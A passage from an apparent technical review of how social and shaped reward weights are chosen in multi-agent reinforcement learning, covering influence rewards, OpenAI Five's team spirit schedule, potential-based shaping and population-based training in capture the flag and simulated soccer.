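The basic version has eight settings, including the learning rate and a bonus for random exploration, so Jaques and colleagues tried random combinations instead of running a full sweep. They also raised the influence weight gradually from zero to β. The table lists some of the best settings they found, with ramp-up times that appear to be in millions of steps.

| Experiment and game | β | Ramp-up | Measure of influence | Other settings |
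|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, Cleanup | 0.146 | 140 | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 1 influencer |
| Basic, Harvest | 0.224 | 140 | Pointwise mutual information | 3 influencers |
| Messages, Cleanup | 2.752 | 1 | KL divergence | α = 0, 9 symbols |
| Messages, Harvest | 4.825 | 8 | KL divergence | α = 1, 7 symbols |
| Model of others, Cleanup | 0.620 | 40 | KL divergence | Prediction loss weight 15.0 |
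| Model of others, Harvest | 2.521 | 226 | KL divergence | Prediction loss weight 10.9 |

In the basic experiment, the best setting for Cleanup gave the influence reward to the influenced agents as well as the influencers, but the best setting for Harvest did not.

The largest β is 33 times the smallest. We cannot conclude that influence needs 33 times as much weight in one game as in another, because β converts influence into apples and the experiments did not all measure influence in the same units. In the earlier example, where the KL divergence was 0.37, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.10, so β would have to be 3.6 times as large to produce the same reward. Pointwise mutual information is calculated for only the action j took. It is 0.59 if j did what k's action made likely and −1.61 if j did the opposite. Its average is also 0.37, but the reward varies much more from step to step.

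Jaques and colleagues found that the method worked with any of these measures, but a weight tuned for one may not suit another. When influence is small, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about a quarter of the KL divergence, so the β of 0.146 in basic Cleanup corresponds to roughly 0.04 in KL units. Converting the weights to the same measure therefore widens their spread.

In the message experiment, β affects only the policy that chooses symbols, and the training objective multiplies that policy's loss by another weight, 0.0758 in Cleanup and 0.0709 in Harvest. Multiplying β by this weight gives about 0.21 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest, much closer to the values in the basic experiment. These products roughly indicate how strongly influence affects the training of the whole network, but not the relative weight of influence and apples in the message policy's reward.

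With α = 0, as in the best setting for messages in Cleanup, there is no such trade-off, because the message policy earns nothing from apples and β scales its entire reward. The scale can still matter, since it changes the size of the learning steps and the balance with the exploration bonus, but 2.752 is not the number of apples that a unit of influence is worth. The result also does not show that agents can do without extrinsic reward, because the policy for acting still learned from apples alone.

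The third experiment offers the cleanest comparison between games because both settings use the KL divergence and the same kind of agent. β is four times as high in Harvest as in Cleanup. An agent with an average influence of 0.1 per step over 1,000 steps would earn the equivalent of 62 apples at the Cleanup weight and 252 at the Harvest weight. Harvest may need a higher weight because apples are more plentiful there. Plain A3C agents earn more than five times as much in Harvest, so a small influence reward could have little effect. But the two settings also differ in ramp-up time and learning rate, and a random search finds good combinations without showing which of their parts matter.

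Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation may depend on the environment and on tuning the trade-off between extrinsic and influence reward. This limits the generality they were aiming for. They had criticised earlier social rewards for being specific to one environment or for requiring agents to see each other's earnings. The influence formula avoids both problems, but choosing β brings them back, because the designer has to train many groups of agents in each game and compare their collective returns.

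### Rewarding agents for others' earnings

For comparison, Jaques and colleagues trained prosocial agents, whose social reward is the sum of the others' earnings. They tried values from 0 to 2 for the weight w on this reward, and 0.85 was best in both games.

The prosocial agents achieved higher collective returns, as expected, but divided them very unequally. In Cleanup, in every setting with a collective return above 20, at least one agent had a return of zero or less. At w = 0.85, an agent gains by giving up an apple whenever the others get at least 1.18 more apples in total. An agent's best choice can then be to spend the whole episode cleaning, even if it never eats, and the weighted sum does not favour taking turns.

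This weight probably carried over between games more easily than β did because both terms count apples, so there are no units to convert. Still, 0.85 is not the best value everywhere, since Guo and colleagues' best weights were 0.5 in Cleanup and 1 in open Harvest. Two random searches also arrived at exactly the same value, which suggests that there were few candidate values to choose from. If so, the true optima could differ somewhat.

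### Selection effects

Jaques and colleagues compare the methods at their best settings, with five random seeds each. The setting with the highest average tends to be one that was lucky. Suppose 100 settings are equally good and the returns of single runs have a standard deviation of 100. Averages over five runs then have a standard deviation of about 45, and the highest of the 100 averages will typically be about 110 points above the true value. With ten settings, it would be about 70 points above.

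The baselines benefit from luck in the same way, and Jaques and colleagues matched the size of the search for the settings all methods share. But the influence agents have additional settings, which give the search more ways to find a high score. The confidence intervals account for differences between seeds but not for the selection of the best setting. Running the chosen setting again with new seeds would remove this bias.

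To show that their method is robust, Jaques and colleagues also plot the five best settings for each method, again with five seeds each. The influence agents keep their lead, which is evidence that their success did not depend on a single lucky setting. But the plot could look the same even if 95 out of 100 settings had failed completely. Results for all the settings, or a test of the Cleanup settings in Harvest, would be more useful to somebody who wants to use the method in a new game.

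Jaques and colleagues also excluded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, as Hughes and colleagues had done. The collective return in these runs was very high because the other four agents had less competition. Excluding these runs probably lowered the reported returns, but the averages describe only groups in which every agent learned to collect apples. A designer would also want to know how often an agent fails to learn this. As another check, Jaques and colleagues multiplied the collective return by a measure of equality, and the influence agents still scored higher.

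### Later tests

Other researchers have tested the influence reward with different learning algorithms, less training or different games, with less encouraging results. Heemskerk (2020), in *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained agents in Cleanup and Harvest with PPO and found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards made a difference. PPO also failed to learn Harvest. Heemskerk did not tune the settings, and a method whose best weights differ so much between games could easily fail without tuning.

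Eugene Vinitsky and Natasha Jaques wrote a public version of the two games, and Heemskerk later helped develop it. The documentation in timf34's copy of *Sequential Social Dilemma Games* gives results for untuned PPO and lists A3C, the algorithm used in the original experiments, as untested.

*From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (Xiang, Cross and colleagues, 2023) did tune each method, with a search that uses earlier results to choose the next settings. In Cleanup, influence agents did only slightly better than selfish PPO agents. They did about as well as agents with a curiosity reward, which rewards them for encountering things they failed to predict and has nothing to do with other agents. But training lasted at most a million steps, while the ramp-up in the original basic experiment took at least 20 million, so the agents may have stopped training too early. The paper also reports that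 the best average target for agents with social value orientation was 75° in Cleanup and 15° in Harvest, and it calls for methods that work in both games with the same settings.

Two further comparisons used games in which the agents share a goal, so they test whether influence helps agents explore, not whether it resolves a social dilemma. *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used a maze where one agent must stand on a switch to let the other through a door. Agents given both Jaques and colleagues' influence reward and a curiosity reward did not learn the task.

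Wang and colleagues also tested whether it is better to reward all influence or only useful influence. In a second maze, a switch opened three doors, but only one led to the room with the reward. Agents rewarded for any effect on each other's movements still treated the three doors alike after 7,400 training updates. Agents whose influence reward also accounted for the other agent's expected rewards learned to focus on the door that led to the reward, and performed better.

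*Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (Fayad and Ibrahim, 2021) found the opposite order in a similar maze. Agents rewarded for any effect on movements succeeded 46 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for those rewarded for useful influence and 25 per cent for those given Jaques and colleagues' reward. In a task where two agents had to push a heavy box together, agents with Jaques and colleagues' reward scored 87 on average, with a standard deviation of 66 across ten runs. With that much variation, a small sweep could easily pick the wrong weight.

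Newer influence rewards measure different things but still need a weight. Wang and colleagues multiply theirs by a coefficient β, and Fayad and Ibrahim use a coefficient λ to balance extrinsic reward against a bonus for unfamiliar behaviour. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards agents for the changes their actions cause in the game's state and scales that reward by a coefficient λ.

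## A hand-made schedule from individual to team reward in OpenAI Five

The best influence weight varied from game to game. In OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2, the designers changed a social weight while training on a single game, raising it by hand as the agents improved. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) describe this method in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Dota 2 has two teams of five players. Each player controls a "hero", collects gold and experience to make it stronger, and tries to help destroy the ancient, the main building in the other team's base. OpenAI Five trained for ten months with PPO by playing against current and past versions of itself. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, in two straight games.

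Copies of one neural network control the five heroes, which win or lose together, so they face no social dilemma over the result. Learning is still hard, because a game lasts about 20,000 steps and a win at the end gives an agent very little information about which of those steps helped or which hero deserves the credit.

### The shaped reward

The designers therefore also rewarded events that human players generally consider good. *Dota Reward Function* (dfarhi, 2018), a description published during the project, reports that the team's Dota experts chose the weights at the start. The table lists some of the final values.

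| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Destroying a first-tier tower | 2.25 | Team |
| Losing the courier, which delivers items | −2 | Team |
| Gaining gold, per unit | 0.006 | Solo |
| Gaining experience, per unit | 0.002 | Solo |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | Solo |
| Dying | −1 | Solo |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Solo |

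A solo reward goes to one hero, while a team reward goes in full to each of the five heroes. The reward for a kill is negative because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and the designers thought the total reward was too high without a deduction. They could not choose each weight separately, because one event often triggers several rewards.

The designers subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that the rewards of all ten heroes add up to zero. OpenAI (2018) explains that this stops the agents from finding situations that benefit both teams. Otherwise, both teams could do well by collecting gold without fighting. The subtraction also gives a team a reason to defend its towers, since losing one now lowers its reward.

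Heroes become much more powerful during a game, so most of the reward would otherwise come from the last part. To give the early game more weight, the designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the number of minutes played. The factor is 0.36 after 20 minutes and about 0.1 after 45, a typical length for a game. Gaining 500 gold is therefore worth 3 points at the start and about 0.3 after 45 minutes, while a win is always worth 5.

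### Team spirit

The designers called their social weight team spirit, or τ. If hero i earns ρ_i and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero learns from

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄

Suppose one hero gains 500 gold at the start of a game and nothing else happens. The table shows how the 3 points are divided before the subtraction for the opposing team. It also shows the equivalent weight w on each teammate's reward when a hero's own reward has a weight of 1.

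| τ | Hero that gained the gold | Each teammate | Equivalent w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2.28 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |

For a team of five, w = τ/(5 − 4τ). At τ = 0.3, a hero values a teammate's gold at 8 per cent of its own, and w reaches one half only at τ = 0.83.

The five shares always add up to 3, so raising τ does not increase the total. It does change the relative value of different events. Team rewards are the same at every τ because all five heroes already receive them, while a solo reward shrinks for the hero that earned it, falling to a fifth of its original size at τ = 1. Destroying a first-tier tower is therefore worth as much to a hero as gaining 375 gold at τ = 0 and 1,875 gold at τ = 1.

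### Why training started with a low value

Berner and colleagues wanted agents to act for the success of the whole team, which means τ = 1. They started with a lower τ to limit the spurious reward that can produce lazy agents, so that each hero could first learn to move, fight and collect gold.

The published schedules differ slightly. In OpenAI's June 2018 announcement, τ rises from 0 to 1. dfarhi, writing a month later, gives a range of 0.2 to 0.97, and Berner and colleagues give 0.3 to 1 for the full ten-month run.

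Berner and colleagues tested the effect of τ by training agents at several fixed values for about a week each, on a much smaller scale. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating that gives random play 0 and on which a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80 per cent of games. Agents with τ = 0 were the fastest to reach a rating of about 125, a little above a simple hand-written bot, but agents with τ = 0.5 reached 150 and 175 sooner.

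This supports starting with a low τ and then raising it, but only for early training. The version that beat the world champions had a rating of 254, and Berner and colleagues hypothesize that τ = 1 is better at that level. They also did not compare a rising schedule with a constant τ of 0.5 over a full run.

A second full-scale agent, Rerun, provides some evidence about the end of the schedule. Berner and colleagues trained it from scratch in two months, using the final version of the game and the software. They kept τ at 0.3 for 13 days and then raised it to 0.8 over a day or two. They had planned to raise it to 1, or full sharing, but Rerun matched OpenAI Five before they did. Rerun eventually won over 98 per cent of its games against OpenAI Five, so full sharing was not necessary to reach this level. No comparison run tested τ = 1 under the same conditions, so Rerun might have done even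 better with it.

Agents could also learn without the event rewards. In a small experiment that rewarded only winning or losing, they reached a rating of 155 but needed far more games than agents with the shaped reward. Team spirit has no effect in that setting because all five heroes always receive the same reward.

### What the designers changed by hand

The main run was too expensive to repeat with different settings, so when progress slowed, Berner and colleagues changed a setting in the running experiment and reversed the change if it did not help. Besides τ, they adjusted the learning rate, the bonus for random exploration and how far ahead the agents looked, which rose from 60 to 840 seconds. They also transferred the trained network more than twenty times to a changed version of the game or a redesigned network, a procedure they call surgery. With so many changes, it is impossible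 to tell from the ten-month run how much τ contributed. OpenAI credited the improvement between its defeats in August 2018 and its victory over OG to eight times more training compute.

The event weights changed less. The rewards for buildings and for winning add up to the same totals in dfarhi's list as in the final one. The reward for killing one of your own team's minor units, which denies the enemy gold, fell from 0.2 to 0.15. The final list adds penalties for losing the courier and rewards for spending gold. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that couriers could not die until six days before the August matches, when the team switched to a single mortal courier. Berner and colleagues leave small changes to the reward weights out of their list of major changes, so we can't reconstruct the full history.

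For a short time, the designers picked τ at random from four values in each game and told the agents which one applied, hoping that they would explore both selfish and selfless play, but this did not seem to help. In the last days before the August matches, the team also repeatedly changed the learning rate by hand, and the agents lost both matches. Berner and colleagues concluded that automated systems should set such values. Researchers had already begun to automate the choice of event rewards in a capture-the-flag game.

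The abandoned experiment with random τ left 128 unneeded numbers in the network. A team member later found that setting them all to zero made the agent win about 55 per cent of games against its unmodified version. Training had not produced this improvement, probably because both versions earned almost the same shaped reward even though one won more often.

The right value of τ may also depend on when other changes are made. Rerun's agents got worse when they could buy the Divine Rapier, a powerful item that anyone can pick up once its owner dies. The original agents did not. Berner and colleagues suspect the difference arose because they had given the original agents the item only after τ reached 1, but they did not test this.

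### Shaping that leaves the goal unchanged

Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping, a method that adds rewards without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this for a single agent. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

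F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. Over an episode, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + …

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s_0) remains. The agent can't change the state it starts in, so the extra reward shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

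Multiplying F by a weight c is the same as multiplying every potential by c, so the shift becomes −cΦ(s_0), which is still the same for every policy. For a single agent, a badly chosen c can therefore slow learning but cannot change which policies are optimal.

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the result to several agents. If we hold the other agents' policies fixed, the cancellation works as before for the remaining agent, so its best responses stay the same. This holds for every agent, so the game's equilibria also stay the same. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) also proved a converse, that any extra reward between states that does not have this form may change the equilibria of some game.

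But the extra reward can influence which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game where the first of two agents chooses between a safe reward of 9 and a coordination task, in which both get 10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they don't. The agents learned to coordinate in 72 per cent of runs without shaping, and in every run with potentials that favoured coordination. When the potentials favoured choosing different actions, the agents never learned to coordinate and settled for the safe 9.

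A plain bonus had a worse effect. When Devlin and Kudenko gave agents a reward of 30 for reaching the state where their actions differed, with no later deduction, the agents learned to fail at the task because the bonus more than offset the −10 for failing.

They also proved that potential-based shaping is equivalent to changing an agent's initial estimates of each state's value. The weight c determines how strongly the designer's hints affect those initial estimates. A single agent will correct for a bad hint given enough experience, but several agents may settle into a worse equilibrium before they do.

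Newer work has relaxed some of the conditions but kept the weight. Devlin and Kudenko's *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* allows the potentials to change during training. *MARS-RA* (2026) uses this result to turn changing estimates of the agents' contributions into potentials, and still multiplies the extra reward by a factor ρ. In practice, the main advantage may be that the weight needs less tuning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested the method on a humanoid running robot and found little gain in learning speed but much less sensitivity to the scale of the extra reward.

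### Why the guarantee did not hold in Dota 2

Berner and colleagues note that the guarantee does not apply to their reward. Under the formula, if gold were part of a hero's potential, the hero would have to give back the reward for collecting gold when it spent or lost that gold. In OpenAI Five, the hero keeps the reward and earns a little more for spending the gold. A team that collects a lot of gold and then loses the game still keeps the reward for collecting it.

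The time scaling also keeps gains and losses from cancelling. A hero that recovers from almost no health to full health at minute 10 earns about 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 points. If it loses that health again at minute 20, the deduction is only 2 × 0.36 = 0.72 points, so it has a net gain of 0.48 points even though its health is back to where it started.

If all the event rewards had been potential-based, changing team spirit (τ) could not have changed the equilibria. Each hero's mixture of its own and its teammates' potentials would itself have been a potential, and the reward for winning is the same for all five heroes at any τ. With the actual rewards, raising τ also changed the agents' objectives.

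### Why such a term cannot resolve a social dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose a designer gives the state after mutual cooperation a potential of 10 and all other states a potential of zero. A player that reaches this state gains 10γ. When the game then ends, the player loses 10, which is also worth 10γ after discounting, so the gain and loss cancel. Cooperating with a cooperator still yields 3 and defecting still yields 5, however large the potential. A large enough weight on the other player's payoff does make cooperation dominant, because the player keeps that reward.

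In Cleanup, a potential that rises as the river gets cleaner would reward an agent for cleaning, then penalize it when the waste returned or the episode ended. Agents might discover sooner that cleaning makes apples grow, but each would still do better by leaving the cleaning to others whenever enough of them were doing it.

Shaping can help if cooperation is already one of several equilibria. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players can punish defection in later rounds, which can make cooperation stable. *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) found that suitably shaped agents could lead adaptive opponents to cooperate in this game. *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) distinguishes steering agents towards the best existing equilibrium from changing their rewards to create a better one. When the Prisoner's Dilemma is played only once, mutual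 defection is the only equilibrium, so the designer has to change the rewards in a way that does not cancel out.

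## Letting match results choose the weights: capture the flag and simulated soccer

The designers of OpenAI Five changed team spirit by hand and kept a change if the agents improved. An algorithm can do the same if it has a score for judging each change, such as the match result in a competitive game. Researchers at the AI lab DeepMind used match results to set reward weights, first in capture the flag and then in simulated soccer.

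### Population-based training

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the algorithm behind both experiments. It trains many agents in parallel and repeats four steps:

1. Each agent trains for a while with its own settings, such as its learning rate or its reward weights.
2. The algorithm gives each agent a score, called its fitness.
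3. Agents with low fitness copy the neural network and the settings of agents with high fitness.
4. The algorithm randomly changes some of the copied settings, and training continues.

In one version, an agent in the bottom fifth copies a random agent from the top fifth, then raises or lowers each copied setting by 20 per cent.

The fitness can differ from the reward the agents learn from, and it must differ when the settings include reward weights. If the algorithm ranked agents by their weighted reward, an agent could rise in the ranking just because its weights had doubled.

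A small example from the paper shows why copying helps. The aim is to maximise 1.2 − (x² + y²), which is highest when x and y are both zero. Two learners start at x = y = 0.9, but each can only maximise a weighted version, 1.2 − (ax² + by²). One has a = 1 and b = 0, and the other has a = 0 and b = 1. If they train separately, each reduces one variable to zero, leaves the other at 0.9 and ends with a score of 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. With population-based training, the weaker learner copies the stronger one's x and y every four steps and slightly changes the direction in which it learns. The pair then reaches the maximum, and most of the improvement comes from copying.

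Population-based training therefore produces a schedule of settings rather than a single best value. In a set of 3D navigation tasks, agents whose settings changed during training did better than agents that used the final settings from the start. Populations of ten or fewer gave erratic results, while 20 to 40 agents were enough for consistent gains. In Atari games, one of the settings was already a weight on an intrinsic reward, although each game had only one player.

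### Evolving 13 reward weights in capture the flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two players try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag they are carrying and is sent back to their own base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Every indoor game takes place on a newly generated map.

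A game lasts 4,500 steps, and agents rewarded only for the final result learned nothing. The researchers therefore gave each agent rewards for 13 events. The table shows how many points the original game awards for each event by default.

| Event | By the agent | By its teammate | By an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing a flag | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Picking up a flag | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Returning a flag | 1 | 0 | 0 |
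| Tagging a player who has the flag | 2 | not counted | 0 |
| Tagging a player without the flag | 1 | not counted | 0 |

In the tagging rows, the last column refers to opponents tagging the agent itself. These points already contain social weights. A teammate's capture is worth five sixths as much as the agent's own, so w is 0.83 for captures, but w is zero for picking up and returning flags.

A full sweep over five values of each weight would take more than 1.2 billion training runs, so Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents, each with its own random weights. The initial weights ranged in size from 0.1 to 10 and were positive for events that help the agent's team and negative for events that hurt it. Mutations changed a weight by 20 per cent at a time, which adjusted its size but never the sign the designers had chosen.

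Agents learned from these internal rewards, but their fitness depended only on winning. The algorithm estimated fitness with Elo ratings, a system from chess that predicts the probability of winning from the difference between two ratings. It periodically compared two agents by predicting the result of a match between two copies of one and two copies of the other. If an agent's estimated chance of winning was below 70 per cent, the losing agent copied the better agent's network, reward weights and other settings. The paper doesn't explain what happens if the agent's chance is, say, 60 per cent, which already makes it the better of the two.

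After copying, each setting had a 5 per cent chance of mutating, and the agent then trained for 1,000 games before it could change again. If the weights mutated independently, about half of all copies kept all 13 event weights unchanged. Doubling a weight takes four increases of 20 per cent, and crossing the initial range takes about 25. Much of the exploration therefore probably came from the random starting values, with mutation making finer adjustments.

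### What the evolved weights added

The best evidence comes from two versions of the agent with the same network and population method. One used Quake's default points and the other used evolved weights. The researchers tested both in a game without opponents, where two teammates fetch as many flags as they can. Agents with the default points scored 14 flags per match, the same as the game's scripted bots, while agents with evolved weights scored 23. The full agent, which also had a network working at two speeds, scored 37.

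None of these agents had trained on the fetching game, so practice alone doesn't explain the gain from 14 to 23. But the game had no opponents, so it didn't test the weights for defending. A designer who tuned 13 fixed weights might also have closed part of the gap, since the default points are only one possible choice. And the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of better weights from the benefit of changing them during training.

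The weights changed a good deal during training. Early on, agents got a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. That reward later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty when an opponent captured the flag doubled. Agents also defended their base more often near the end of training, as we would expect from the higher penalty.

The complete system was stronger than the human players. In a tournament with 40 people experienced in such games, pairs of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans. A human paired with an agent beat two agents in 5 per cent of games. Two professional game testers practised for twelve hours against the same pair of agents and won only 25 per cent of games on new maps.

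Faster reactions explain part of this advantage. The agents hit 80 per cent of their tags, compared with 48 per cent for humans. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), a later account of the project, reports that strong human players won 21 per cent of games against agents that saw the game with a delay of 267 milliseconds. These matches tested the whole agent, so we can't tell from them how much the evolved weights contributed.

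### Separate reward channels in soccer

In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained a population of 32 agents to play two-against-two soccer with simulated physics. Each player is a sphere with two arms and a head, and a match ends after the first goal or after 45 seconds. Agents earn a reward for scoring and a penalty for conceding. To help agents learn to move, the researchers added two rewards at every step, one for moving towards the ball and one for the ball moving towards the opponents' goal.

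Neither of these extra rewards encourages teamwork. If the weight on moving towards the ball is too high, both players on a team will chase it and get in each other's way. Liu and colleagues let the algorithm adjust the weights. In one variant, it also adjusted a separate discount factor for each reward, so that an agent maximised the expected value of

Σ_j α_j Σ_t γ_j^t r_j(t)

where r_j(t) is reward j at step t, α_j is its weight and γ_j is its discount factor. Liu and colleagues call each of these separately weighted rewards a channel.

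An example shows why the discount factors are separate. Players act every 0.05 seconds, so a full match has 900 steps. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step for running at the ball and can expect a goal, worth 1 point, in ten seconds (200 steps). The table shows the discounted values before weighting.

| Discount factor | Running at the ball for a full match | Goal in ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
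| 0.99 | 100 | 0.13 |
| 0.999 | 594 | 0.82 |

If both rewards share a discount factor, raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 makes each about six times as valuable, so the goal reward gains almost nothing relative to the running reward. With separate factors, the agent can take distant goals into account while counting only the next moment's reward for running. Separate factors also mean that we can't judge a reward's importance from its weight α alone.

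The algorithm copied agents more readily than the rule in capture the flag might suggest. An agent copied another if its expected win rate against that agent fell below 0.47, which corresponds to an Elo rating only 21 points lower. It copied the better agent's network, but only about half of its settings, chosen at random. Each setting then had a 10 per cent chance of mutating. To keep the population from becoming too uniform, agents had to process 2 billion frames before their first copy and another 400 million before each later one.

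### From chasing the ball to passing

The weight on moving towards the ball quickly fell relative to the other weights. The players at first ran at the ball as fast as they could and crowded around it, but as the weights changed, they began to spread out and kick it upfield. In the variant with separate discount factors, agents came to plan further ahead for goals but to value only the immediate reward for running at the ball.

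The penalty for conceding a goal shrank towards zero early in training and grew again near the end. Liu and colleagues interpret this as agents learning to score first and to defend later. A designer would probably not have thought to schedule these changes.

The players learned to pass although none of their rewards was for passing. The total number of passes stayed about the same, but passes of more than ten metres became much more common, until they were as frequent as interceptions over that distance. The researchers also set up a test in which a player with the ball faced two opponents and had a teammate on one side. They ran 100 episodes with the teammate on each side and counted passes and interceptions during the first five seconds.

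| Training so far | Teammate's side | Passes | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion steps | One side | 0 | 100 |
| 5 billion steps | Other side | 31 | 90 |
| 80 billion steps | One side | 76 | 24 |
| 80 billion steps | Other side | 56 | 27 |

After 5 billion steps, the player tried to dribble past the opponents wherever its teammate stood. After 80 billion, it looked for the pass.

It is harder to say how much of this progress came from evolving the reward weights, because every version with the extra rewards also used evolution to adjust learning rates and exploration. Liu and colleagues did not train a version with the same extra rewards at fixed weights, so the experiment shows that teamwork can develop with evolved weights, but not that it requires them.

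The separate discount factors had mixed results. Agents with them took 15 billion steps to reach an average lead of 0.2 goals against a set of test teams, while otherwise similar agents with a shared factor took 35 billion. But the agents with a shared factor were better by the end. In a tournament among Liu and colleagues' own trained teams, however, the agents with separate factors had the highest Elo rating. Liu and colleagues suspect that the training population was less varied than the test teams.

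In the later *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) again used population-based training, for both practice drills and full matches. They rewarded only each team's closest player to the ball for moving towards it. This removes the incentive for both teammates to chase the ball, so the algorithm no longer has to find a weight that limits this behaviour.

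### What a population costs

In capture the flag, each of the 30 agents in the population played about 450,000 five-minute games, which is more than four years of play per agent and about 128 years in total. The researchers ran 1,920 games at once. With enough hardware to train all the agents in parallel, training a population takes no longer than a single training run, but it needs many times the computing power.

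A smaller population can run on a single machine. In *Sample Factory*, Petrenko, Huang and colleagues (2020) used a server with 36 processor cores and four graphics cards to train eight agents to duel in the video game Doom. Every 5 million frames, the algorithm randomly changed settings of the weaker 70 per cent of agents, including their reward weights, by a factor of 1.2. Each agent trained for 2.5 billion frames, and together they collected about 18 years of simulated experience.

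In a single-player version of Doom, the server processed about 154,000 frames per second for eight agents. At this speed, the whole experiment would take about a day and a half. Multiplayer games can run two to three times slower, so it would take 3 to 4.5 days with them. Training 12 agents instead of four lowered the total speed by only 5 per cent, but each agent got about a third as many frames per second.

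The self-play agent beat an agent trained against scripted bots in 78 of 100 matches, lost 3 and drew 19. Petrenko and colleagues evolved the reward weights for both agents, so this result mainly shows the value of varied opponents.

### When quick gains mislead the search

Population-based training judges a setting by how well agents are doing now, so it can discard one that would have led to better results later. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, measured this problem on simulated robots by comparing populations of 32 agents with random search, in which 32 agents keep their initial settings and never copy each other. After 50 million steps, population-based training was better or about as good in most tasks. After a billion steps, it did worse than random search in four out of five.

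| Simulated robot | Random search | Population-based training | Several copying rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

Doulazmi and colleagues identify two causes. Lowering the learning rate often brings an immediate improvement, so the algorithm keeps selecting lower rates until agents can no longer escape a mediocre solution, such as a humanoid running on one leg. Repeated copying also makes the agents more and more alike.

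Their improved version, shown in the last column, divides the population into four groups that copy every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. If an agent in a slower group does better than one in a faster group, the faster group can copy both its network and its settings. Slower groups can copy only the network from faster groups, which protects the slower groups from settings chosen for quick gains. The improved version did best in all five tasks. Training the humanoid for 3 billion steps took about 30 hours on two A100 graphics cards.

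They tuned the learning rate and the exploration bonus, but the same problem could affect reward weights. Chasing the ball becomes useful before passing does, and scoring before defending. In soccer, the early decline of the penalty for conceding could have become permanent. Mutations change a weight by a percentage, so a penalty that has fallen to 1 per cent of its original size needs about 25 increases of 20 per cent to recover, unless the agent can copy a higher value from another agent in the population.

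Doulazmi and colleagues also ran populations in which every agent had the same fixed settings and could only copy networks. Copying alone improved the results in some tasks because it spreads the policies of agents that were lucky in their exploration. An evolved reward weight may therefore have survived partly by luck, like the best settings in the influence experiments. Checking this would require training several populations from scratch.

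Researchers are still extending population-based training and applying it to new problems. *Isaac Lab* (2025), a simulator for training robots, includes it because some runs stall while others progress quickly. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) adds restarts, and *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) models the algorithm mathematically as fast learning combined with slower copying and mutation. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models with eight learners. The full method did better than eight learners that started with the same variety of settings but never copied or mutated. This comparison isolates the value of copying and mutation during training better than the capture the flag and soccer experiments did, though it doesn't separate the effects of individual settings.

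### What makes a match result a good fitness

Winning is a useful fitness measure because an agent can't improve it just by changing its own reward weights. But it stops being useful once every agent wins all its matches. Petrenko and colleagues' agents soon beat the scripted bots in every match, so the researchers switched the fitness measure to the number of kills. In self-play, winning remained useful because the opponents improved too.

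A win rate also depends on the opponents. Among ten soccer teams from earlier training runs, Liu and colleagues found three that formed a cycle. Team A won or drew 59.7 per cent of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1 per cent against C, and C won or drew 65.3 per cent against A. The Elo ratings put B first and A fifth, although A usually won or drew against B. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock gets a higher Elo rating if more scissors players join the tournament, without having improved. In the same way, evolution can select reward weights that exploit a habit of the current population.

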